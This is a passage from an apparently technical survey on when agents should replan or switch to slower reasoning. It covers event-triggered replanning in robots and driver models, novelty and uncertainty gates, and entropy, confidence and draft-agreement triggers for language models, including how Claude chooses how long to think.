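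The total grows faster in more urgent situations. If λε is 0.05 at every step because a distant car is slowing gently, E reaches 1 after 20 steps, or 4 seconds. If λε is 0.35 because the car is braking hard, E passes 1 after three steps, or 0.6 seconds. In one of the simulations, a car travelling 1.5 seconds ahead at 54 kilometres per hour brakes sharply. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough evidence and 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals, so it starts to slow 1.4 seconds after the car in front.

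Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further adjustment on a third, in which a car at a junction turns into the driver's lane without giving way. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator.

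Without accumulation, the model replanned at every step and reacted much sooner than people do. At the junction, it therefore avoided every collision with a car that approached without stopping. But when an oncoming car moved only partway into the lane, the model usually crashed. It braked immediately because neither side looked safe, and by the time a safe side became clear, it had stopped and could no longer steer out of the way. Waiting before replanning can therefore let an agent learn something useful, but it also leaves less time to act.

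This trigger takes much more computation than a subtraction. The model has to forecast the other vehicle's movements and the outcome of its own plan at every step, and it skips only the search for a new plan. That is reasonable for Schumann and colleagues, who aim to reproduce human behaviour rather than save computation. Their results show that the quality of the search matters as well as its timing. In the situation where most people collided with the oncoming car, the model collided in 82.3% of simulations, but in 51.6% when it considered ten times as many candidate plans at each replan.

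The robot in Suganda and Hu (2026), *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation*, also replans based on what it expects to happen next. It forecasts the paths of moving obstacles and surrounds each forecast with a margin based on the size of recent forecast errors. It then adds up the risk over the coming steps, giving more weight to the worst cases, and changes its speed or route when the total exceeds a limit. In a simulation where the forecast errors changed over time, the robot had 77.8% fewer collisions than with simpler replanning triggers. In a crowd of 30 obstacles, it succeeded in 97 of 100 trials, compared with 96 when it only corrected unsafe commands without replanning. Replanning added little there because the alternatives were about as risky as the robot's current plan.

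### Adjusting the threshold to the situation

*AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a replanning trigger designed to save computation. It works with planners that test many action sequences on a neural network trained to predict their consequences. These planners usually make a new plan at every step, which takes many queries to the network. AdaReP keeps using the last plan while events stay close enough to the plan's predictions.

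At each step, AdaReP calculates the distance d between the situation it observes and the one the plan predicted, with both represented as lists of numbers. It replans if d exceeds a threshold that changes over time:

threshold = ε₀ × e^(−a × D) × e^(−b × L).

Here ε₀ is the largest deviation the agent ever tolerates, and D is the average deviation over recent steps. L is the recent average change in the situation per unit of action, a rough estimate of how sensitive the situation is to small errors. The constants a and b determine how strongly D and L lower the threshold. The agent also replans when it reaches the end of its plan.

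Sensitivity matters because an error can grow while the agent follows an old plan. If every step doubles a deviation, an error of 1 millimetre becomes 32 millimetres after five steps. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the upper bound on the performance an agent loses by replanning at fixed intervals may grow exponentially with the interval's length.

For example, when a robot opens a door, a small movement of its hand near the hinge turns the door much further than the same movement near the handle. Suppose that ε₀ and a are both 1, b is 0.5, D is 0.2, and L is 0.5 far from the hinge and 2 near it. The threshold is then 0.64 far from the hinge and 0.30 near it, so a deviation of 0.4 would trigger replanning only near the hinge.

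Cheng and colleagues tested AdaReP on a robot arm that opened doors and moved a T-shaped block. AdaReP reduced the planner's queries by more than 80%, and the arm succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 when it replanned at every step. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that querying the planner less often made the arm less successful. The savings were smaller in simulations, at 35% and 59% with two networks that predict images and 55% on average across 30 other control tasks. Blurred or noisy images made the planner run more often than it needed to, because the observed situation looked different from the predicted one even when the plan was still good.

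In the image-based simulations, AdaReP also needed fewer queries than replanning at fixed intervals or with a fixed threshold. Cheng and colleagues had tuned every method to keep its success rate within 0.02 of the rate for replanning at every step, so the difference suggests that AdaReP's timing helps. A stricter test would compare a trigger with a schedule that replans equally often, but at moments chosen regardless of the situation.

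### How often to replan, and how hard to search

*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, run in November 2026. In the simulation, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a table, and an attempt succeeds if the block covers more than 95% of a target area within 35 steps. They trained ten versions of the controller from different random starting points and gave each the same 64 tasks. The results below are averages over the ten versions.

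Each controller uses three neural networks to predict how the pusher and block will move. To make a plan, it scores 32 candidate sequences of six actions, then bases a second round of 32 on the best five. Each network predicts 12 steps ahead for each candidate, so a plan takes 3 × 32 × 12 × 2 = 2,304 predictions. Between plans, the controller carries out actions from the last plan.

The controllers solved 33.7 of the 64 tasks when they replanned at every step, 29.4 at every second step, 21.4 at every third, 16.8 at every fourth, and 12.9 at every sixth. The 95% interval for the difference between replanning at every step and at every fourth step is 11.6 to 22.2 tasks, and all ten controllers did better when they replanned at every step.

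Frequent replanning may help because it corrects the networks' prediction errors before they accumulate, or because a controller that plans four times as often also does four times as much searching. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations by giving the controller that replanned every fourth step four times as much computation for each plan. When it used the extra computation to run eight rounds of search instead of two, it solved 34.2 tasks, about as many as the controller that replanned at every step. The interval for the difference runs from 5.5 tasks worse to 6.7 tasks better.

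The extra computation helped much less when the controller spent it on 128 candidates per round instead of 32. It then solved 23.5 tasks, 10.2 fewer than replanning at every step. More rounds refine the best candidates found so far, while more candidates mostly widen the search. Zhang and colleagues had planned the comparison with more candidates in advance, but chose the one with more rounds after seeing the results. They did not test replanning at every step with eight rounds, so frequent replanning might still help when each search is thorough.

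A second experiment also suggests that frequent replanning helps mainly for reasons other than correcting prediction errors. Zhang and colleagues replaced the neural networks with the simulator, which predicts the block's movements exactly. Although the planner then had no prediction errors to correct, it solved 60 tasks when it replanned at every step and 42 when it replanned at every fourth, a drop about as large as the one with learned predictions. Each replan gives the controller another chance to find a better sequence of actions and lets it look further ahead as the block moves.

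Deeper searches take longer, which could matter for a robot that has to keep moving. On Zhang and colleagues' laptop, planning took 19 milliseconds with two rounds and 77 with eight, out of the 100 milliseconds available for each step. The simulation applied every plan without delay, so the results do not include any harm from waiting for a longer search.

### Comparing triggers with random timing

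Zhang and colleagues then tested four triggers. The execution-error rule fires when the observed positions of the pusher and block differ from the plan's predictions by more than a fixed threshold. AdaReP makes a similar comparison, but its threshold is not fixed. The disagreement rule fires when the three networks make different predictions for the next step. The near-contact rule fires when the plan predicts that the pusher is about to touch or leave the block, because predictions might be least reliable then. The geometry rule fires when the pusher has moved close to the block, or away from it, since the last plan. Under every rule, the controller also had to replan after six steps.

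More frequent replanning improves results on this task, so a rule that fires often will look good even if it fires at useless moments. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each rule a rate-matched control, which replans at random moments but equally often overall. The control replans with probability p at each step and, like the rules, must replan if six steps have passed since its last replan. Its long-run rate is p / (1 − (1 − p)⁶) replans per step. To match a rule that replans 0.36 times per step, p needs to be about 0.33. Each control attempted each task 20 times with different random timings.

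The random control has to replan as often as the rule it is compared with, and in an earlier pilot study it replanned more often. Zhang and colleagues had set its probability from a different set of tasks, where the near-contact rule fired on 36% of the steps on which it could fire. On the test tasks, the rule fired on only 21%. Random timing solved 30 tasks in the pilot and the rule solved 20, which made the rule's choice of moments look particularly bad. With ten controllers and an accurate match, the difference shrank from 10 tasks to 1.6, and its interval included zero.

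Zhang and colleagues tried four thresholds for each of the first three rules. They ran each controller on practice tasks, recorded the size of each signal at every step, and set the thresholds at the 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The geometry rule has no adjustable threshold, so there were 13 settings in all. They chose the 75th percentile in advance for their main comparison. At that setting, none of the rules solved clearly more tasks than random timing.

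One possible reason is that a rule with a high threshold rarely triggers replanning. At the 75th percentile, the signal triggered only 37% of the execution-error rule's replans, and the six-step limit forced the rest. At lower thresholds, four settings did better than random timing. The largest advantage was 4.9 tasks, for the execution-error rule at the 50th percentile. Two of the four advantages remained statistically significant after correcting for the 13 settings tested.

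### Borrowing a schedule from another task

Unlike the rules, the rate-matched control spreads its replans fairly evenly over the 35 steps. During the first ten steps, the execution-error rule at the 50th percentile replanned 0.52 times per step, compared with 0.40 for its random control. Most successes happened early; with replanning at every step, 27.4 of 33.7 successes came by step 10. A rule could therefore beat random timing by replanning more at the start, whether or not its signal identified useful moments to replan.

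To test this, Zhang and colleagues introduced a schedule-shuffled control. They recorded the steps at which a rule made the controller replan on each task and used that schedule on a different task. If the rule had replanned at steps 0, 1, 3 and 8 while moving one block, the controller would replan at those same steps while moving another, whatever happened to the second block. Across the 64 tasks, the control replans exactly as often as the rule at each step and keeps the same gaps between replans. It removes only the connection between the schedule and events in the current task.

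The table gives the number of tasks solved at the four settings chosen in advance and at the four that beat random timing.

| Rule | Threshold (percentile) | Replans per step | Solved by the rule | Solved with a borrowed schedule | Solved with random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error | 75 | 0.23 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| Disagreement | 75 | 0.23 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 16.1 |
| Near-contact | 75 | 0.34 | 19.7 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
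| Geometry | none | 0.26 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 17.4 |
| Execution error | 25 | 0.56 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 27.8 |
| Execution error | 50 | 0.36 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 22.2 |
| Disagreement | 25 | 0.48 | 29.5 | 28.7 | 26.0 |
| Near-contact | 50 | 0.63 | 33.0 | 31.5 | 29.1 |

No rule solved clearly more tasks than its borrowed schedules at any of the 13 settings. The execution-error rule at the 50th percentile, which had the largest advantage over random timing, had no advantage over borrowed schedules. The geometry rule did somewhat worse than the schedules it had produced on other tasks, but the difference was not significant after correction. Borrowed schedules beat random timing at nine of the 13 settings, and at seven after correction.

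The borrowed schedules probably did well because they replanned early, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this directly. They could have done so with a schedule that used no signal and replanned often for the first ten steps and rarely afterwards. The experiment shows that the current signal added little once the controller had a good schedule. It does not show that someone could have found that schedule without the signal, because the borrowed schedules came from the rules.

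At the 75th percentile, the near-contact rule fired on 88% of the steps where the pusher began or stopped touching the block, as intended, but it beat neither control. The networks' errors were large whenever the block moved, so their predictions were not unusually poor at those steps. Their average error in the block's position was 1.58 pixels when contact began or ended and 1.76 pixels during continuous pushing. As a share of the distance the block moved, however, the error was larger when contact changed, at 22% compared with 16% during continuous pushing.

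The disagreement rule produced the most encouraging result of any signal. Zhang and colleagues also recorded the largest share of the target that the block covered during each attempt. At the 75th percentile, the disagreement rule improved this share by 0.009 over borrowed schedules, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.062). By comparison, replanning at every step instead of every fourth step improved the share by 0.033.

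A signal could still have a moderate advantage over borrowed schedules. The intervals rule out a benefit of more than 3.8 tasks out of 64 at any setting, but replanning every third step solved only 4.6 more tasks than replanning every fourth, so a signal could help almost as much as that change. Five further controllers that estimated positions from images gave similar results, but with wider intervals.

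The choice of tasks may also have limited how much the triggers could help. All 64 tasks involve short pushes of the same block from similar starting positions, so a replanning schedule that suits one is likely to suit another. Nothing disturbs the block during an attempt either, so a suitable schedule may work as well as a trigger. Zhang and colleagues expect that disturbances, more varied tasks or a stronger search could change the result.

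Timing has mattered in at least one other system. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Bøhn and colleagues on a simulated pendulum balanced on a moving cart. A neural network learned when the controller should recalculate. Recalculating at fixed intervals instead, with the same amount of computation, raised the controller's penalty score by 35%. The experiment did not test random timing or borrowed schedules, so part of the advantage could have come from the general shape of the learned schedule.

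The pushing results also don't contradict the savings that Cheng and colleagues report for AdaReP. AdaReP's threshold adapts to the situation, and they tested it with different planners and networks from those in the pushing experiments. They asked how much computation a robot can save while keeping its success rate, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked whether replanning is better timed when a signal triggers it than when it follows a schedule that ignores the situation. A trigger could save most of a planner's computation even if its timing is no better than that of a good schedule.

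### When the model is wrong

Zhang and colleagues also made the table more slippery, so that the block kept sliding after the pusher stopped. They had trained the networks only on a table where the block stops almost at once. The execution-error rule fired more often as the table became more slippery, as a surprise trigger should. Under the original conditions, it fired on 10% of the steps where it could fire. On four increasingly slippery tables, this rose to 21%, 30%, 45% and 56%.

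More frequent replanning did not make up for the change. Even when the controller replanned at every step, it went from solving 33.7 tasks to solving 23.0, 11.3, 5.0 and 4.0. The execution-error rule solved 18.5, 11.3, 5.0 and 4.3. A planner with exact predictions still solved 55, 56, 45 and 44, so most of the tasks remained solvable. The trigger correctly detected that the block was not moving as expected, but every new plan relied on the same outdated predictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest updating the networks while the controller is running, or giving them a measure of how slippery the table is, but they tested neither.

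## Novelty and confidence gates that switch AI systems to slower modes

Comparing events with a forecast works only for an agent that already has a plan. An agent that usually acts without a plan needs a different signal to trigger planning. Many systems use a gate that checks this signal at every step. A fast mode chooses the next action unless the signal is high, in which case a slow mode does. In robots the slow mode is usually a planner, and in language models it is a long stretch of written reasoning.

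### A planner and a network that imitates it

In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) added a gate to TD-MPC2, an existing controller for simulated robots. TD-MPC2 converts each observation into a list of numbers, z, that describes the situation. At every step, its planner samples 512 sequences of actions, predicts the reward of each with a learned model, and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. The robot carries out only the first action of the resulting sequence before the planner runs again.

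The new system, Fast-TD-MPC, also has a small neural network that imitates the planner. Goh and colleagues recorded the action that the planner chose for each z and trained the network to produce the same one. The network takes about 0.4 milliseconds to choose an action, whereas the planner takes about 26. But the imitation can fail in situations unlike the recorded ones, so the gate measures how unusual z is, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

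g(z) = (z − z̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z̄).

z̄ is the average of the z values recorded while the small network controlled the robot, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in z varies and which ones vary together. The small network acts if g(z) is at or below a threshold τ, and otherwise the planner acts.

Suppose z had only two numbers, a walking robot's speed and its stride rate, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 above average, g is 4.2. If speed is 2 above average and stride rate is 2 below, g is 80, because the two normally rise together. Checking how far each number is from its average separately would not distinguish these cases.

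Computing g takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so the gate makes up for that time if it skips the planner on one step in a hundred. This easily meets Kim and colleagues' condition that arbitration must not cancel the saving. The average delay depends almost entirely on how often the planner runs. Steps averaged 10.9 milliseconds, including simulation time, when the planner ran on 33% of them, and 27.9 milliseconds when it ran on all of them.

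Goh and colleagues also tried cutting the number of candidate sequences in every plan from 512 to 64. This saved only 0.4 milliseconds per step, and the average score on one collection of tasks fell from 820 to 639. Most of the planner's time is fixed overhead on the graphics processor, so they could save much of it only by skipping the planner.

### Choosing the threshold

The simplest rule treats every state the small network visits as familiar. Goh and colleagues calculated g for a separate sample of these states and set τ at a percentile of the scores. They used the median by default and also tried the 75th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles.

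The planner ran more often than the threshold's percentile would imply. Over three of the four collections of tasks, it ran on 81% of steps with the threshold at the median and on 33% with the threshold at the 90th percentile. This is probably because the planner takes the robot into states that the small network seldom reaches, which the gate classifies as unusual.

An alternative rule labels a state as familiar only if the small network earned at least as much reward there as the planner earned on average at the same point in the task. The threshold is halfway between the median g of the states that pass this test and the median g of those that fail. On simulated limbs driven by muscles, this rule and the default percentile rule both succeeded 39% of the time, but the delay per step was 15.7 milliseconds with this rule and 31.4 with the default. On another collection of tasks, the reward-based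 rule scored 744, while a percentile rule scored 785 with almost the same delay. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold varies with the task and that users may need to try several.

### Planning on a fixed fraction of steps

Goh and colleagues tested whether the gate's timing was useful by comparing it with fixed schedules that run the planner every second, third, fifth or tenth step. They used 103 tasks from four collections. DMControl covers tasks such as walking and balancing, Meta-World and ManiSkill2 involve handling objects, and MyoSuite contains the muscle-driven limbs. The table shows the average score or success rate and the average delay per step. The gate's threshold is the 90th percentile, except on ManiSkill2, where it is the 75th.

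| Tasks | Planner always | Small network always | Gate | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (score) | 820, 27.3 ms | 623, 1.6 ms | 785, 6.5 ms | 743, 6.6 ms (every fifth step) |
| Meta-World (success) | 84%, 26.9 ms | 87%, 2.5 ms | 85%, 12.2 ms | 86%, 4.9 ms (every tenth step) |
| MyoSuite (success) | 40%, 35.5 ms | 35%, 3.6 ms | 37%, 22.6 ms | 40%, 6.6 ms (every tenth step) |
| ManiSkill2 (success) | 65%, 45.9 ms | 19%, 10.7 ms | 47%, 23.3 ms | 42%, 22.3 ms (every third step) |

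The gate did best on DMControl, where it scored 785, compared with 743 for an evenly spaced schedule with the same delay. The 95% intervals (±58 and ±74) overlap, but they mostly reflect how much scores differ between tasks, so the overlap does not rule out a consistent advantage. An evenly spaced schedule is easier to beat than the borrowed schedules in Zhang and colleagues' pushing experiment.

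On MyoSuite, planning at every tenth step worked as well as planning at every step. The gate ran the planner on 60% of steps and did slightly worse, with more than three times the delay of the fixed schedule. Many states were unusual enough to trigger planning, but planning evidently helped little in them. On Meta-World, the small network did at least as well alone as with any amount of planning, so the best gate there would never have triggered planning. Distance from familiar states measures how risky it is to trust the imitation, not how much better the planner would do.

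The ManiSkill2 results are too uncertain to favour either method because their intervals extend more than 40 points on each side. Goh and colleagues conclude that timing matters most when only a few states need planning, and that a fixed schedule is a simpler choice otherwise.

### Planning more under disturbance

A gate should be more useful when conditions change unpredictably. Goh and colleagues tested this on 102 of the tasks by adding noise to the robot's observations and actions, kicking it suddenly, altering gravity and pushing it at random moments, all in the same runs. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, planning rose from 18% to 45% of steps on DMControl and from 39% to 82% on Meta-World. In one DMControl episode, a kick to a robot walking backwards raised g above the threshold, and the planner ran for several steps before the small network resumed.

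The extra planning raised scores on DMControl. Under disturbance, the small network alone scored 405, the planner alone 616, and the gated system 586 with half the planner's delay. Planning at every second step scored only slightly less than the gated system, at 577, with about the same delay. But this fixed schedule is just as slow in calm conditions, when the gated system needs less than half the time. On Meta-World, the success rates were 47% for the small network, 49% for the gated system and 51% for constant planning. The gate detected the disturbances there too, but planning could do little to counteract them.

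Goh and colleagues describe their gate as reactive because it detects an unusual state only after the robot has reached it. By then the robot may be unable to recover, in which case planning is wasted. They suggest using the learned model to anticipate unusual states, although making predictions at every step would slow the gate down. All of their experiments were in simulation.

### Waiting for a language model's plan

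A gate can also measure the fast mode's own uncertainty. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) tested PACT, which combines a small reactive network with a language model that makes plans. They used FrozenLake, a grid game in which the player has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The reactive network learned on 100 maps and then had to play on new ones.

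To estimate uncertainty, PACT runs the reactive network several times on the same observation, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. Run i gives each action a a probability pᵢ(a), and p̄(a) is the average over all N runs. The uncertainty is

U = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) ln[pᵢ(a) / p̄(a)].

If one run gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, U is 0.10. If both runs give 0.5 and 0.5, U is zero. U therefore rises when runs disagree, which is a sign of estimation uncertainty, but not when the network consistently rates two actions as equally good.

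Gavenski and colleagues found that U averaged about 0.09 on a separate set of maps, and they set the threshold slightly higher, at 0.1. When U exceeds 0.1, the player stops and waits for the language model to finish a plan, up to a time limit. The language model proposes a route one move at a time, and PACT simulates the route with hand-written rules to check that it avoids the holes and reaches the goal. The player then follows the checked plan without using the reactive network.

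On a six-by-six map with slippery ice, PACT earned an average reward of 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.64 for the reactive network and 0.47 for the language model alone. On an eight-by-eight map without slipping, PACT earned 1.00, the reactive network 0.79 and the language model 0.42.

The trigger probably accounts for only part of PACT's performance. An earlier system called ASK also consults a language model when uncertainty is high, but it requests one move at a time instead of a checked plan. It scored 0.63 on the slippery map and 0.74 on the larger one, slightly less than the reactive network alone. PACT's language model also begins planning from the first observation, and the player can adopt the plan as soon as it is ready, even if U has stayed low. The threshold mainly determines when the player waits, and Gavenski and colleagues did not compare it with waiting at random moments.

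### Learning when to plan

Labiosa and Hanna replaced the hand-set threshold with a gate that learns by trial and error to reach the goal in as little total time as possible, counting both planning and acting. The gate receives an uncertainty score from four reactive networks, the distance to the goal and its previous choice, along with the same information from its last few decisions. It selects either a single reactive action or a short, medium or long plan. Each action takes one unit of time and each step of planning depth takes half a unit, so making and carrying out a ten-step plan takes 15 units.

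The gate was faster than always reacting, or always making plans of one length, in all five simulated environments. Its advantage was largest when a robot arm reached around obstacles and when the agent pushed boxes into place. The box task took 24.3 units on average with the gate and 44.7 with the best fixed choice. In a simple navigation task, the averages were much closer, at 39.6 and 41.2. Labiosa and Hanna did not test the gate against a schedule that mixes reacting and planning in the same proportions, so the results do not separate the benefit of good timing from the benefit of mixing the two.

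Retraining the gate without the uncertainty score raised the average time over the five environments from 24.1 to 36.8, and removing only the earlier observations raised it to 43.5. A single reading of uncertainty is evidently less useful than a record of whether the agent has been making progress, although most of both increases came from the box task.

Labiosa and Hanna excluded the raw state of the environment from the gate's inputs because a gate that learned from raw states would become unreliable in the same unfamiliar situations as the reactive networks. A disagreement score or a distance can mean much the same thing in a new maze as in an old one. In environments with discrete actions, however, their uncertainty score is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities. If all four networks assign a probability of 0.5 to each of two actions, the score is 0.69 nats, whereas PACT's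 measure would be zero. The gate may therefore sometimes treat indifference between equally good actions as uncertainty.

The learned gate planned less often after training with a longer planning time, which a fixed threshold on uncertainty would not do by itself. It also stopped planning as the reactive networks improved by copying the planner. But the planner in these experiments had a perfect model, and the environment did not change during planning, so the gate never had to learn that a plan could be wrong or arrive too late.

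### When measuring uncertainty takes too long

Running a small network several times may be practical, but repeatedly sampling from a large one can use up the time the gate was meant to save. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models produce a chunk of actions at once, 50 in the experiments described here. The robot carries out some of them, then the model produces a new chunk from the latest images.

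A robot can decide how many actions to carry out by sampling four chunks of actions for each observation and checking where they diverge. Wang and colleagues had the robot follow the average of the four chunks until their variance passed a threshold. Producing four chunks instead of one took much longer, and they found that this delay would make the method hard to use on a real robot.

The results also depended heavily on the threshold. In a simulated stapler-pressing task, the robot succeeded in 40% of attempts with a threshold of 0.01 and 72% with a threshold of 0.05. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, it succeeded in 70.3% of attempts at 0.01, 68.9% at 0.05, 79.2% at 0.1 and 77.6% at 0.3. Choosing the number of actions at random gave 83.3%, and the best fixed number gave 91.9%. Random choice may have changed the number of replans, and averaging four chunks may itself have made the movements worse,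 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. Still, sampling four times as much brought no visible benefit on these tasks.

Wang and colleagues' method uses attention weights, which show how strongly each action in a chunk depends on the others. The model already computes these weights, so reading them adds almost no delay. The method succeeded on 92.1% of LIBERO-10 attempts, about the same as using the best fixed number of actions, but it doesn't require searching for that number.

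### Token entropy in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each one, it gives every possible token a probability, so a measure of uncertainty is available at almost no extra cost. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses the entropy of this distribution,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

and interrupts the model to start slower reasoning when H crosses a threshold. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, H is 1 bit. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, H is 0.08 bits.

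High entropy can reflect a choice of wording rather than uncertainty about the answer. A model that is about equally likely to begin a sentence with "So" or "Therefore" has an entropy of about 1 bit, although the choice doesn't matter. Some evidence suggests that high entropy often marks more important points. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examined the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each piece of reasoning and found that "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems" were common among them. Reasoning could plausibly branch at these words, but their frequency does not show that extra computation there would improve the answer.

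Designers often set the threshold from the model's usual entropy. *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (2026) sets it at the 95th percentile of entropy in an ordinary run on the same dataset, up to a limit of 2.5 nats, so about 5% of tokens get extra processing. This makes the amount of computation predictable, but easy and hard datasets get roughly the same share of extra processing. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) puts the gate inside the network, where it switches on attention, a more demanding way of looking back over earlier text, when entropy exceeds a typical value by 0.2 standard deviations. The typical value and the standard deviation come from training and stay fixed afterwards, even if the model later works on very different text.

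A system can also use entropy to decide when to stop reasoning. *EntroCut* (2026) describes a method that pauses the reasoning at points where the model seems about to reconsider, adds a phrase that introduces a final answer, and measures the entropy of the tokens that would follow. If the entropy is low enough, the model answers. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) supports such a rule more directly by measuring how much accuracy improved when a model continued reasoning from different points. The improvement was largest when confidence was low and fell sharply as confidence rose. On average, then, confidence indicates how much further computation would help, so it can serve as a trigger.

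*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that much of what confidence filters detect is the length of the reasoning chain. Shorter chains are more often correct, so counting tokens might give some of the same benefit. *CoRefine* (2026) found that confidence early in a chain was misleading and that confidence in general did not reliably indicate a correct answer. It proposes using the pattern of confidence over the whole chain, such as sudden drops, to decide whether to continue.

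A drop in confidence also does not show how to continue. *DeepLook* (2026) therefore uses drops only to start a search. The model writes several short continuations, then devotes more computation to those where its confidence stays high. This is closer to planning than writing for longer is, because the model looks ahead before committing to a line of reasoning.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) measured how often a confidence gate misses errors that a slower mode would correct. The system judges other models' answers, either quickly or after written reasoning. The fast mode made 1,523 such errors, and the gate sent 1,459 of these cases (95.8%) to the slow mode. In the other 64, the fast mode's confidence was too high to trigger the gate. The capture rate is impressive only if the gate also left many cases to the fast mode, because a gate that always chose the slow mode would have caught all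 1,523.

### Stated confidence

A system can also prompt the model to output a confidence score, such as 0.9, and start longer reasoning if the score is below a threshold, such as 0.8. This works even when the developer cannot see token probabilities. When they are available, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how to get a finer estimate from the probabilities of the first digit after the decimal point. If the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 8 a probability of 0.4, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91.

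A model's stated confidence is easy to obtain but may contain little information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reviews evidence that it can be nearly useless for separating right answers from wrong ones, and that entropy from a single answer does substantially better. Other studies have found the opposite. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that the method of comparison can change which signal looks better even when the answers are identical. Developers therefore have to test the signals in the setting where the gate will operate.

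Training can make confidence estimates more useful. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, the probability that a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one was 0.836 before extra training and 0.877 after it. These figures are for the digit-based estimate on familiar kinds of question.

How the model arrives at its stated number is less clear. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) considers whether the model forms an estimate while it answers and retrieves it later, or works one out only when asked. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites evidence for the first possibility. If that is right, the model has already done most of the work of judging its answer by the time it is prompted for the number to use in a gate.

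### Agreement between draft answers

If a model gives different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. *DART* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a gate for models that can answer either directly or after long reasoning. It gets two direct answers from the model, accepts the answer if they agree, and switches the model to reasoning if they differ. It also gives the model a larger reasoning budget when the direct answers have higher entropy.

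Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.7, makes one common mistake with probability 0.2, and otherwise makes a mistake that it is unlikely to repeat. Two drafts agree on the correct answer 49% of the time and on the common mistake 4% of the time. The model reasons in the remaining 47% of cases, and about 92% of the answers that DART accepts without reasoning are correct. But if the model makes the common mistake with probability 0.9, the drafts agree on it 81% of the time, and DART accepts it without reasoning even though such questions most need reasoning.

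On 500 competition mathematics problems, the model Qwen3-8B answered 76.6% correctly without reasoning and 85.6% when it always reasoned. With DART, it answered 88.2% correctly and reasoned on only 22% of the problems. On harder, Olympiad-level problems, it scored 69.8% with DART and 71.5% when it always reasoned. Neither difference between DART and always reasoning was statistically significant, so DART seems to have roughly preserved accuracy while reasoning less.

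DART reduced the tokens that Qwen3-8B used for reasoning by 67% on the competition problems and 45% on the Olympiad problems, but total tokens, which include the drafts, fell by only 35% and 9%. On hard problems, the two drafts often disagree, and DART then has to generate the reasoning as well. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) tries to avoid this sort of extra generation by using signs of uncertainty in a single chain of reasoning to decide whether to sample more.

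DART's largest gains were in programming, but these are harder to interpret because it compared draft programs by running them on the benchmark's own tests, which also determine whether an answer counts as correct. Someone writing a new program may not have such tests.

Lee, Hong and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B whether it needed to reason. This saved only 4% of tokens on the competition problems and none on the Olympiad problems, which suggests that the model almost always chose to reason. Asking for a confidence score saved about a quarter of the tokens on each set. Accuracy stayed at 85.8% on the competition problems but fell to 54.9% on the Olympiad problems. For this model, testing whether it could repeat its answer worked better than asking it to assess itself.

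### How Claude chooses how long to think

Developers can also train a model to decide for itself when to use slower reasoning. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* based its training reward on the value of computation, penalizing unnecessary reasoning. The trained model used 38% fewer tokens on average than one prompted with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, without losing accuracy.

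According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude now "decides for itself whether to think and how much" on every request, based on how complex the request is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. Anthropic does not name a separate signal, such as entropy, that triggers the reasoning. Some Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, now reject requests that set a fixed allowance for thinking, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service.

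Developers can still use an effort setting to influence whether and how much Claude thinks. At the default level, "high", Claude almost always thinks, so it mostly decides how much. At "medium" it may skip thinking for simple questions, and at "low" it keeps thinking to a minimum. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Anthropic explains that the setting also affects how many files Claude reads, how much it checks its work and how far it continues before consulting the user.

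Written instructions also shift that threshold. A developer can tell Claude to answer directly when in doubt, or ask it to think hard about a particular message. Anthropic warns that the exact wording can matter and that discouraging thinking may make answers worse on tasks that need it. It advises developers to try each instruction on a sample of their own requests and compare how often Claude thinks, how long it takes and how good the answers are.

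## Why a new situation can leave the signal low

Every gate depends on a signal that should rise when the fast mode is likely to fail, but the world can change without raising it. The signal may stay low because no outcome has yet contradicted the agent's cached values, or because the old plan still works even though a better one has become possible. The agent's representation may also omit what changed, or the detector may measure something other than unfamiliarity. Lowering the threshold in these cases mostly adds false alarms, because the signal is barely higher than usual.

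### No outcome has contradicted the cached value

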